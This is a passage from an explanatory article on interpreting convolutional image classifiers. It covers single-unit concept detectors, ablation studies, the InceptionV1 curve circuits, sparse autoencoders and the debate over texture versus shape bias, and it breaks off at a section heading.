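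The rotation does not change the layer's discriminative power. If *g* is the rest of the network and *r* is the rotated activations, then $g(Q^{\mathsf T} r)$ gives the original output, because $Q^{\mathsf T}$ undoes the rotation. The longer version also tests whether a network can learn from rotated activations. Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers, then reset and retrained the three fully connected layers. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

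So single units match human concepts much more often than random directions do, but neither accuracy nor a linear probe can detect this difference. A linear probe scores the same before and after the rotation because its weights can compensate for *Q*.

The comparison is only with random directions, so a direction chosen to fit a particular concept might match it better than any unit. The count also leaves out features spread over several units. The alignment is also not inevitable. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for the axes to rotate during training.

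### Looking for 105 annotated parts

Parts are the least certain step in the hierarchy. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked for them in an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects in PASCAL, a smaller dataset. They studied 105 kinds of part, such as a cat's ear or a car's door, from 16 object classes. Annotators had marked these parts in the PASCAL photographs.

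Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted every local peak in a unit's activation map as a detection. They tested the units under very favorable conditions. They showed the network only the region around each object, in photographs from the network's training set. For each unit and part, they fitted a regression that moved and resized the detected box to match the part better. They then used a search algorithm to find the best combination of units for each part.

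A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.4. The final score was average precision, which is high only if the units detect most examples of the part with few false alarms. The table gives the mean over all 105 parts.

| Mean average precision | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single unit | 9.0% | 12.4% | 16.5% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
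| Best combination | 9.6% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 21.1% | 24.2% |

The researchers counted a part as having emerged if the best combination in layer 5 scored above 30%. Only 34 of the 105 parts met this threshold, including bicycle wheels (64%) and cats' heads (59%). Aeroplane engines (7%) and human feet (3%) scored far lower. When the researchers ignored false alarms and counted every part for which a combination found more than half of the examples, the number rose to 71. Many combinations therefore respond to the part but also to many other things.

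Even 34 may be too high. With its box adjusted, the best unit in layer 1 scored 73% for the body of a bottle and 49% for the torso of a horse. Layer 1 filters detect edges and colours, so these scores must come mostly from the regression, which can do well by drawing a large box when the part fills most of the object. In layer 5, average precision also had a correlation of 0.7 with part size. Wheels and people's heads are better evidence of matching units, because they scored around 60% despite being fairly small.

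Training on scenes produced weaker part detectors here than training on ImageNet, although it produced more object detectors in Network Dissection. The mean score in layer 5 was 18.1% for an AlexNet trained on scenes and 23.2% for one trained on ImageNet.

### Why the strongest images flatter a unit

PASCAL's annotations leave out some parts, such as door handles, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also had two annotators judge all 256 units in layer 5, separately for each class of object. The annotators saw the ten images of that class that activated the unit most, and looked for a concept that the highlighted areas shared in at least seven of the images.

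On average, 7% of the units matched a part of the object, or about 18 units per class. Another 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. The annotators found nothing consistent in 78%. These are averages per class, so a unit with no clear role in images of cars might still match a part of a cat. One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

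The researchers then set each unit's activations to zero and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Only about nine units per class had a clear effect, and 40% of those matched a part, a much higher share than among the other units. The average class score started at 69.2 and fell by 48.6 points when these few units were removed together, compared with 28.8 points when all the others were removed.

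Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this overlap may have misled earlier researchers who inspected units by eye. If the important units attract attention, parts will seem more common than they are. This explanation doesn't fit Zeiler and Fergus's layer-by-layer pictures very well, because they chose those units at random.

Their other explanation, that earlier researchers looked only at each unit's strongest responses, fits the results better. The network had units for 59 of the 105 annotated parts when each unit was judged by the ten images per class that activated it most strongly, compared with 34 when judged by average precision.

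In the rotation test, Zhou and colleagues similarly found a random combination of units whose top images consistently showed heads, but whose IoU over the whole set was lower than that of the best single unit.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows the weakness with a made-up unit that responds only to pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

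| Proposed label | Share of activating images that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

All three images that activate the unit show animals, so someone who sees only those cannot tell that "animal" is too broad. IoU also counts the animals that don't activate the unit, so "pet" scores higher. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures and found that IoU was one of five to pass two basic checks, while judging only the top images failed. This favours the score in Network Dissection over the human ratings that Bau and colleagues used to validate it, but it doesn't justify a cut-off as low as 0.04.

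### Missing words and false alarms

A fixed list of concepts makes the count too low. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify a unit that detects something missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room. It may also reject a unit for being too specific; for example, a detector for the legs of wooden stools would overlap with only a small part of the area labelled "chair".

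Later methods have loosened this restriction. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists some that combine several concepts into one label and others that choose labels with a model trained on images and text. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses no fixed list. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws it, and the unit's response guides the next proposal. Predefined vocabularies had missed an average of 25% of the concepts it found.

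Other critics think the count is too high. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured the responses of AlexNet's units to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Monarch butterflies appeared in 59 of the 60 images that most strongly activated one unit in layer 6. This unit would count as a detector under the criterion used in the 2014 study of scene networks, which required more than 75% of a unit's top 60 images to show the same thing. But those 59 images were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 other monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. With the activation threshold set to best separate monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

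Much of that last figure comes from the rarity of monarchs, which made up less than 0.2% of the photographs. If a unit responded to every monarch and only 10% of the other images, about 98% of the images it responded to would still not be monarchs. The missed monarchs are stronger evidence against the unit, because the share it missed does not depend on how rare monarchs are.

Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. In VGG-16 trained on scenes, two units tied for the highest IoU for buses, and buses made up 45 and 53 of their 100 strongest images. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had none in its top 100. A random 100 photographs would include fewer than one bus on average, so the VGG-16 units do favour buses, but the GoogLeNet result shows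 that a unit with a high IoU on Broden may not favour buses in other photographs. The test may be a little harsh, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm.

Gale and colleagues say that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit responds to most images of the object, and more than half of the images it responds to show the object. They found no unit in the hidden layers that qualified as a detector.

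### Removing units from a trained network

A unit can be a poor detector and still matter to the network. Earlier ablation experiments had suggested that highly selective units were unimportant, because removing them reduced overall accuracy no more than removing others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes even when overall accuracy barely changes. Removing a unit that responds to beds from a scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

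The worst drop among 365 classes will look large even if the changes are partly random. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions from the same layer, which caused smaller worst-case drops than removing units. The rotation test showed that units match human concepts better than random directions do, and this control shows that particular classes also depend more on units.

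Bau and colleagues extended the method to groups of units in their 2020 study. Using training images, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given scene class. They then set whole groups to zero, without retraining, and tested the network on new images. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

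| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern seen for ski resorts held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. Overall accuracy changed little when 20 units were removed, which suggests that setting units to zero did not simply push the later layers into an unnatural state, since that should have lowered accuracy on other classes too.

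The 2020 study also tested an aeroplane unit, with an IoU of 0.09, on ImageNet photographs. A simple threshold on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two groups. This result and that of Gale and colleagues can both be true of the same unit, despite seeming to conflict, because the false-alarm figure depends heavily on how rare the object is and balanced accuracy does not. Only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are aeroplanes. If the unit is right 85.6% of the time on each group, then in a set with equal numbers from every category, about 99% of the images above the threshold will show something else.

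The removal experiments are good evidence that the network uses these units, but it is harder to say whether it uses them as detectors of snow or beds. Gale and colleagues had already argued that the AlexNet results would look the same if the units responded to unknown features that are merely more common in some classes than others. The names of the four ski-resort units make this less likely, since a random set of correlated features would not describe a ski resort so neatly. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tend to match a concept more closely. But removing a unit removes all its responses, including any to things other than snow.

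## How InceptionV1 builds curves from edges

Researchers have to read a network's weights to see how it computes a feature from earlier ones, because labelled pixels and removal experiments don't show this. The Circuits project, which a team at OpenAI began publishing in 2020, did this for InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them.

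A weight between two units means little until we know what both units respond to, so the researchers first had to describe thousands of units. They looked at photographs and also generated, for each unit, an image that strongly excites it.

### Making an image that excites a unit

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the method. It starts from an image *x* of random noise, calculates the gradient of the unit's activation *a* with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

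$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. For the edge filter (−1, +1), the gradient is −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right one, so each step darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one, turning the noise into an edge.

Simply adjusting pixels to excite a deeper unit produces fine patterns that don't resemble anything in a photograph. Strided convolutions and pooling leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which seem to be part of the cause. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert randomly shift, rescale and rotate the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. They also adjust the image as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel, which keeps fine detail from dominating. A typical image took 2,560 steps.

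Unlike a deconvnet projection, the optimised image contains nothing from a particular photograph. But it shows only what produces an extreme response in a unit, and sometimes only one of several things that do. The image for one unit in layer 4a looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the images mostly had fur in common. Photographs supported this reading, since the unit also responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

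### From edges to boundaries in five layers

InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutional layers. The next two, 3a and 3b, each run several branches in parallel, with filters of different widths, and join the outputs. The Circuits researchers sorted the 1,056 units in these five layers into families of similar units.

| Layer | Typical new features | What they are built from |
|---|---|---|
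| First | Oriented edges, colour contrasts | Pixels |
| Second | Edges of either polarity | Opposite edge filters |
| Third | Lines, corners, tiny curves | Edges arranged along a path |
| 3a | Larger curves, small circles, eye-like shapes, triangles | Lines and small curves |
| 3b | Object boundaries, spirals, crude heads | Curves, edges, changes of colour and texture |

The bright bar from the first section can illustrate the step from the first layer to the second. An edge's polarity describes which side is bright, so a filter and its negative detect opposite polarities.

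| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 2 2 2 9 9 9 9 2 2 |
| Filter (−1, +1), rectified | 0 0 7 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Filter (+1, −1), rectified | 0 0 0 0 0 0 7 0 |
| Second-layer unit, weight 1 on each | 0 0 7 0 0 0 7 0 |

The second-layer unit responds to both edges, and its output stays the same if we swap bright and dark. This depends on the rectifier, because without it the two filters' outputs would be exact opposites and add up to zero everywhere.

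The same combination also makes the unit less sensitive to position. Real edge filters often have several stripes, like (−1, +2, −1), and respond to an edge only at some offsets. On the pixels 2 2 2 9 9 9, this filter gives 0 −7 7 0, which the rectifier turns into 0 0 7 0. The negated filter gives 0 7 0 0 after rectification. Their sum is 0 7 7 0, which covers both positions next to the edge.

Filters in InceptionV1's second layer cover only one position, so a single weight connects each pair of units. The researchers could therefore read the connections directly. They compare the second-layer units to complex cells, whose wiring Hubel and Wiesel could only infer.

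In the third layer, 3 × 3 filters combine neighbouring edge detectors. Edges in a row make a line detector, and edges whose angle changes gradually make a tiny-curve detector. Lines account for about a quarter of this layer's units. In 3a, some units combine small curves into circle detectors, which also respond to eyes. Others respond to black-and-white regions. Almost all of their large weights are negative, so they are active where the colour detectors are not.

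Later layers may use a unit for something other than what its inputs suggest. The triangle detectors in 3a receive input from line detectors, as expected, but later units seem to use them mostly to detect several edges at once or to find convex boundaries.

### Detecting a boundary from blur

An object's boundary does not always have a clear edge. Often the object is in focus and the background is blurred. Fifteen units in 3a respond to this kind of change, where there is fine detail on one side and only coarse variation on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) traces how the network builds and uses these units.

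The weights suggest that 3a builds such a unit by placing third-layer detectors for fine and coarse texture, which have no direction, on opposite sides of the unit's window. The other plausible way was to line up third-layer detectors that already had a direction. The researchers split the weights into two components with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. One component responded to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, at nearly any orientation. Each unit in 3a had positive weights for one component and negative weights for the other on one side of its window, and the signs were reversed on the other side.

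In 3b, boundary detectors combine these units with others for edges, colour contrast and line ends. One of these detectors responds to a vertical boundary whichever side has the fine detail, just as the second-layer unit ignores polarity. Of the 20 units in 3b with the strongest weights from this family, eight help detect boundaries. The rest include units for curves and textures, so even a well-understood feature contributes to several others.

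AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet contain similar detectors, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The researchers also recovered the fine and coarse components from the weights of AlexNet, a ResNet and InceptionV3. This is better evidence for a shared hierarchy than similar pictures alone, because both the features and the way they are built match.

### The ten curve units

The project's most detailed study covers ten units in 3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each unit responding to a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) drew artificial curves and varied their orientation, radius and colour. The most effective curves raised a unit's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. As a curve rotated, one unit's response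 faded and the next unit's grew.

The units respond less reliably to photographs. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one unit had responded to them. Strong responses almost always came from curves, but they were rare. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. Once the researchers allowed for how often each level of activation occurs, they also found that the unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. Gale and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their butterfly unit. Cammarata and colleagues attributed at least part of the curve unit's failure to labelling errors, since faint curves are hard to sort by eye. They also found that barely visible changes to an artificial curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

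The evidence on how the network builds these units is stronger. Layer 3a has its own, less precise curve units, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each curve unit in 3b. When two connected units have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The 3b unit therefore responds when small pieces of curve lie along that path, each at roughly the right angle. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the path are negative. This probably helps explain why 3b units don't respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, although 3a units respond to them weakly.

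Olah and colleagues simplify the weights to read them. The 5 × 5 filters follow a narrower layer of 1 × 1 filters, and the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together, ignoring a rectifier between them. They also leave out many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

To check that the large weights are enough, the researchers wrote a program that set the weights of a new network without training it. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that the program covered hundreds of units over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) reports that the new network's curve units responded to artificial curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. So edges and lines, combined in the way the researchers describe, are enough to produce curve detectors. The test can't rule out that the trained network also does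 something else with the weights they left out.

### Parts and objects in later layers

The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* has become a standard illustration of the whole hierarchy. Google Research's short announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a network that first detects edges, then uses edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects. The article's appendix describes optimised images for the units from 3a onwards.

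| Layer | What the optimised images showed |
|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | Local textures, more complex in 3b |
| 4a | Complex patterns and some parts, such as dogs' eyes |
| 4b | Billiard balls, trees against the sky |
| 4c | Wheels, houses, dogs on leads |
| 4d | Snouts, snake heads, primates |
| 4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | Candles, balls, traffic lights |
| 5b | Mostly collages with no clear subject |

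The general direction matches the usual account, but the announcement also claims that each stage uses the previous one, which these images can't show. The appendix describes textures in layers 3a and 3b, but later circuit work examined the weights and found detectors for curves, circles and boundaries in the same layers. The network builds shapes such as curves from lines and edges, without a texture stage in between.

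Olah and colleagues traced the weights from parts to objects for a few units in the middle layers. One unit in layer 4c responds to cars. It has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its receptive field and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The unit is a textbook example of an object detector built from part detectors, which Zeiler and Fergus could not establish from their pictures.

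A circuit for dogs' heads is less direct. Over several layers, separate units detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. A later unit adds the two groups' outputs together and responds to either, in the same way that the second-layer edge unit combines two polarities. Olah and colleagues note that signals for some parts of the head also reach the later units by more direct routes, so the circuit is not a strict sequence of stages.

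Some evidence suggests that the network uses these units. According to Olah's slides, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slides give no error rate and no comparison with removing other units, so this evidence is weaker than that from the group removals by Bau and colleagues.

### Units that do not fit

The circuits above are the clearest cases. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The researchers also sorted the early units into families. They believe some of these are real groupings, but call many others "categories of convenience". They studied a few units for months and others for a few minutes.

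Layers also mix simple and complex features. Layer 3b has detectors for small heads as well as units that respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another. Several units in the same layer respond to parts of animals but also to many other things, and can't be described briefly. In 4e, many units distinguish between animal species, but others detect the textures of things like bread and cauliflower. The units in the last layer are the hardest to describe, although a simple hierarchy would have the clearest object detectors there.

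Sometimes the level of a feature is a matter of judgement. One unit in 4a seemed to detect upward curves but also responded to two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as detecting tilted circles in three dimensions, and they treat 4a as the layer where shapes and objects become hard to distinguish. Automatic labels may not settle such cases. Network Dissection matched one 3b unit to cats, but the unit seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

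Other units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in 4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. These have no obvious property in common, and the optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork separately. Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, are a serious obstacle to interpreting circuits, because if a unit with five unrelated responses feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

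The car unit in 4c suggests how mixed responses arise. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. A layer with 100 units has only 100 mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

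### Separating mixed responses

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a second, small network that takes the activations of one layer, *x*, and rebuilds them as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The vector *b* is constant, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature *i*, which is never negative. There are more features than units. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The usual version also penalises the sum of the strengths, so only a few features are active at a time.

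Suppose a layer has two units, and a dog adds (1, 0) to their activations, a cat (0, 1) and a car (0.7, 0.7). Each unit responds to cars and to one of the animals. A photograph of a car produces (2.1, 2.1). The autoencoder could describe this as 2.1 of "dog" plus 2.1 of "cat", with strengths that sum to 4.2, or as 3 of "car". The penalty favours "car" because its total is lower. Nobody gives the autoencoder these names, so a person or another model still has to work out what each direction represents.

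Some curve orientations have no dedicated unit among InceptionV1's ten curve units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers and found features that closely match the known curve units, as well as others that fill several of the gaps. The network already represented those missing curves as combinations of units, so inspecting one unit at a time would miss them.

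Gorton also examined a unit in 3b that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. To test whether the third was an error, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The feature for both orientations shrank and the other two grew. This supports the idea that the unit mixes two separate features, but it also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its settings.

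Gorton presents the results as an early report based on examples. The main experiments on 3b covered only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, because Gorton assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in one branch had about a fifth of its positive weight in other branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features.

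*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to layers 4a to 4e, using autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest features for each position. In 4b, the features concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch tended to respond to animals in particular poses or positions. In 4d and 4e, they were more often specific to a species or breed. A branch of 1 × 1 filters in 4d held many of the colour features. This makes sense because such filters cannot compare neighbouring positions, although earlier layers have already compared some of them.

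Features differ within a layer as well as with depth. Bozoukov describes a progression from animal parts in specific positions to whole animals, but his example circuit runs partly the other way. Features for animals facing left and right in 4b lead to a general animal feature in 4c, which leads to features for white fur and dogs' legs in 4d. He found these links by removing a feature's activation and looking for the largest change in the next layer. This is evidence that the earlier features influence the later ones, but one chosen circuit can't establish the usual order.

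### One feature for every orientation

Filling the gaps raises the question of how many curve detectors there are. An autoencoder with more features could divide the circle of orientations more finely, and no property of curves sets a limit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the division comes from the method. Their autoencoder groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks are active, but lets activations vary freely within each block. Each feature is then a subspace. How far the activations extend into it shows how strongly the feature is present, and their position within it shows which variety of the feature it is.

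In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for artificial curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activations traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues broke this loop into harmonics, which are components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn:

$$m(\theta) \approx \sum_{\omega=1}^{3}\left(u_\omega \cos\omega\theta + v_\omega \sin\omega\theta\right)$$

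Here $\theta$ is the orientation of the curve, $m$ is the block's activations minus their average, and each pair of vectors $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ spans a plane. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first harmonic takes a different value at every orientation, while the second has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees.

The table shows how a narrowly tuned unit can come from such a loop. It gives the output of a unit that reads only the first harmonic and of one that averages all three, after scaling them to the same size.

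| Angle from the best orientation | 0° | 30° | 45° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmonic only | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of three | 1 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

After rectification, the second unit responds almost only to curves within 45 degrees of its best orientation. Similarly, the curve unit that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely had its most negative values, before rectification, for curves more than 45 degrees from its best orientation. Changing the weights on the same six directions can move the peak to any other orientation. The ten original units and Gorton's extra features can therefore all be parts of one feature, each peaking at a different orientation. Video models have a similar circular code for the direction of motion.

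Fel and colleagues gave the block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and enough harmonics can describe any closed loop. They therefore compared the result with a random baseline, which did not show the same concentration in the first few harmonics. They describe their analysis of InceptionV1 as statistical, and they did not change the block's activations to see whether later layers respond to the loop as a whole. Their evidence that the loop is a single feature therefore concerns how the layer represents it, and doesn't yet establish that the network uses it as one.

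Single units still match human concepts more often than random directions do, as the rotation test by Bau and colleagues showed. But a unit that matches a concept may be only part of a larger feature, like a curve unit, or a mixture of several features, like the cat and car unit. Counting units can therefore overstate the number of features in the first case and understate it in the second.

If each layer represents orientation as one continuous feature, the circuit from 3a to 3b still exists but is simpler to describe. Olah and colleagues had noticed that the grid of weights between two curve units rotates with the units' orientation. Under this interpretation, the separate grids are samples of a single rule for building larger curves from smaller ones.

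## Texture against shape in the final classification

InceptionV1 contains detectors for curves, wheels and dogs' heads, but a network can compute a cat's outline and still classify the photograph by the fur. The removal experiments showed that units matching parts and objects affect the final category. The experiments didn't separate shape from texture, since a unit that responds to dogs' heads may respond to the head's outline or to its fur.

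In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the effects of texture and shape by making images in which the two indicate different classes. They contrasted the hierarchy described by LeCun and colleagues with the alternative view that local texture matters more than overall shape.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin, covering the same 16 categories. They kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly, so each cue (a property that indicates a category) was enough on its own for correct classification.

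They then combined the images in pairs by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a picture until its activations in a trained network resemble those of both originals in different ways. For the shape, the activations must match those of the object photograph position by position. For the texture, only the Gram matrix has to match:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_x a_i(x)\,a_j(x)$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit *i* at position *x*, so $G_{ij}$ measures how strongly units *i* and *j* are active together across the image. The sum discards the positions, so elephant skin spreads over the whole picture, including the background.

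Ten people saw 1,280 of these pictures in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit visual processing. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers gave instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture and told participants there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet categories onto those 16 categories.

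The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the picture's shape or its texture. It excludes the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1 contains circuits that detect curves and cars, but when an image's shape and texture indicated different classes, its classification matched the texture about twice as often as the shape.

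A simpler experiment had also suggested that the networks relied on texture. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But ImageNet contains mostly ordinary photographs, so the networks may have done badly because these pictures were unfamiliar. The conflict pictures were meant to avoid this problem by keeping the statistics of natural images.

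### Small patches and restyled photographs

A network could follow texture this often only if texture were a good guide to the categories it learned. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well images can be classified from small patches. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so the receptive fields of its last units were only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The resulting BagNets score every patch for every category and average the scores over the image.

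A BagNet ignores how the patches are arranged. As Brendel and Bethge point out, five separate wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. It also uses cues unrelated to an object's shape, and often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it. Even so, a BagNet with patches 17 pixels wide matched AlexNet's accuracy.

BagNets, which add up evidence from small image patches, show that ImageNet can be classified well without whole shapes, but an ordinary network might still use them. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested whether standard networks behave similarly. If masking one part of an image lowers a BagNet's score for a category by 2 and masking another lowers it by 3, masking both lowers it by 5, provided the parts are far enough apart. VGG-16 behaved in nearly the same way for parts more than 30 pixels apart.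 Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from this additive pattern, so they do combine information across larger areas.

They also scrambled photographs with a method that preserves Gram matrices, which are statistics of a network's own hidden layers. VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. However, preserving these statistics may make the images easier for a network than for a person.

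Geirhos and colleagues next asked whether the preference for texture came from the architecture or the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. This mostly preserved the outlines, but texture no longer indicated the category. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | Original ImageNet | Restyled ImageNet |
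|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The BagNets' drop in accuracy confirms that restyling removes much of the local information. A full ResNet-50 performed far better. After training on restyled images, it followed the shape in 81% of its scored answers to the conflict pictures, up from 22%. It also reached 82.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs without further training, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on restyled ones. The architecture can therefore learn to classify by something other than local texture, but training on ordinary ImageNet does not require it to.

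The jump from 22% to 81% could mean that the network recognises shapes better or just that it recognises textures worse, because the score is a ratio and either change raises it.

### What the conflict pictures contain

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of the experiment. One is that the texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network gathers evidence from every position, so more of the image provides evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's.

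The texture images also contain colour and often pieces of outline. Geirhos and colleagues made a "bottle texture" from a photograph of many bottles side by side, reasoning that a crowd of objects looks like a texture. A network that classifies this picture as "bottle" may be recognising the shape of an individual bottle.

The third caveat is that the icons participants clicked showed the outlines of the objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. In another version, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shapes, but these participants still answered by shape to a substantial extent. That suggests a strong habit, but they used the same icons, so the result doesn't rule out the icons' influence.

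Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People may therefore have answered by shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

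When Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks with all 1,000 ImageNet categories as possible answers, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, on average. About three-quarters of the answers matched neither. The ratio of shape to texture matches leaves these answers out, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

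Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict pictures with a test that shows shapes and textures in separate pictures and scores how highly the network ranks the correct category for each. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. The result near one half may partly reflect the test's design, because they chose half of the categories for their distinctive shapes and half for their distinctive textures, and aimed to make both equally recognisable.

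### Changing the amount of texture

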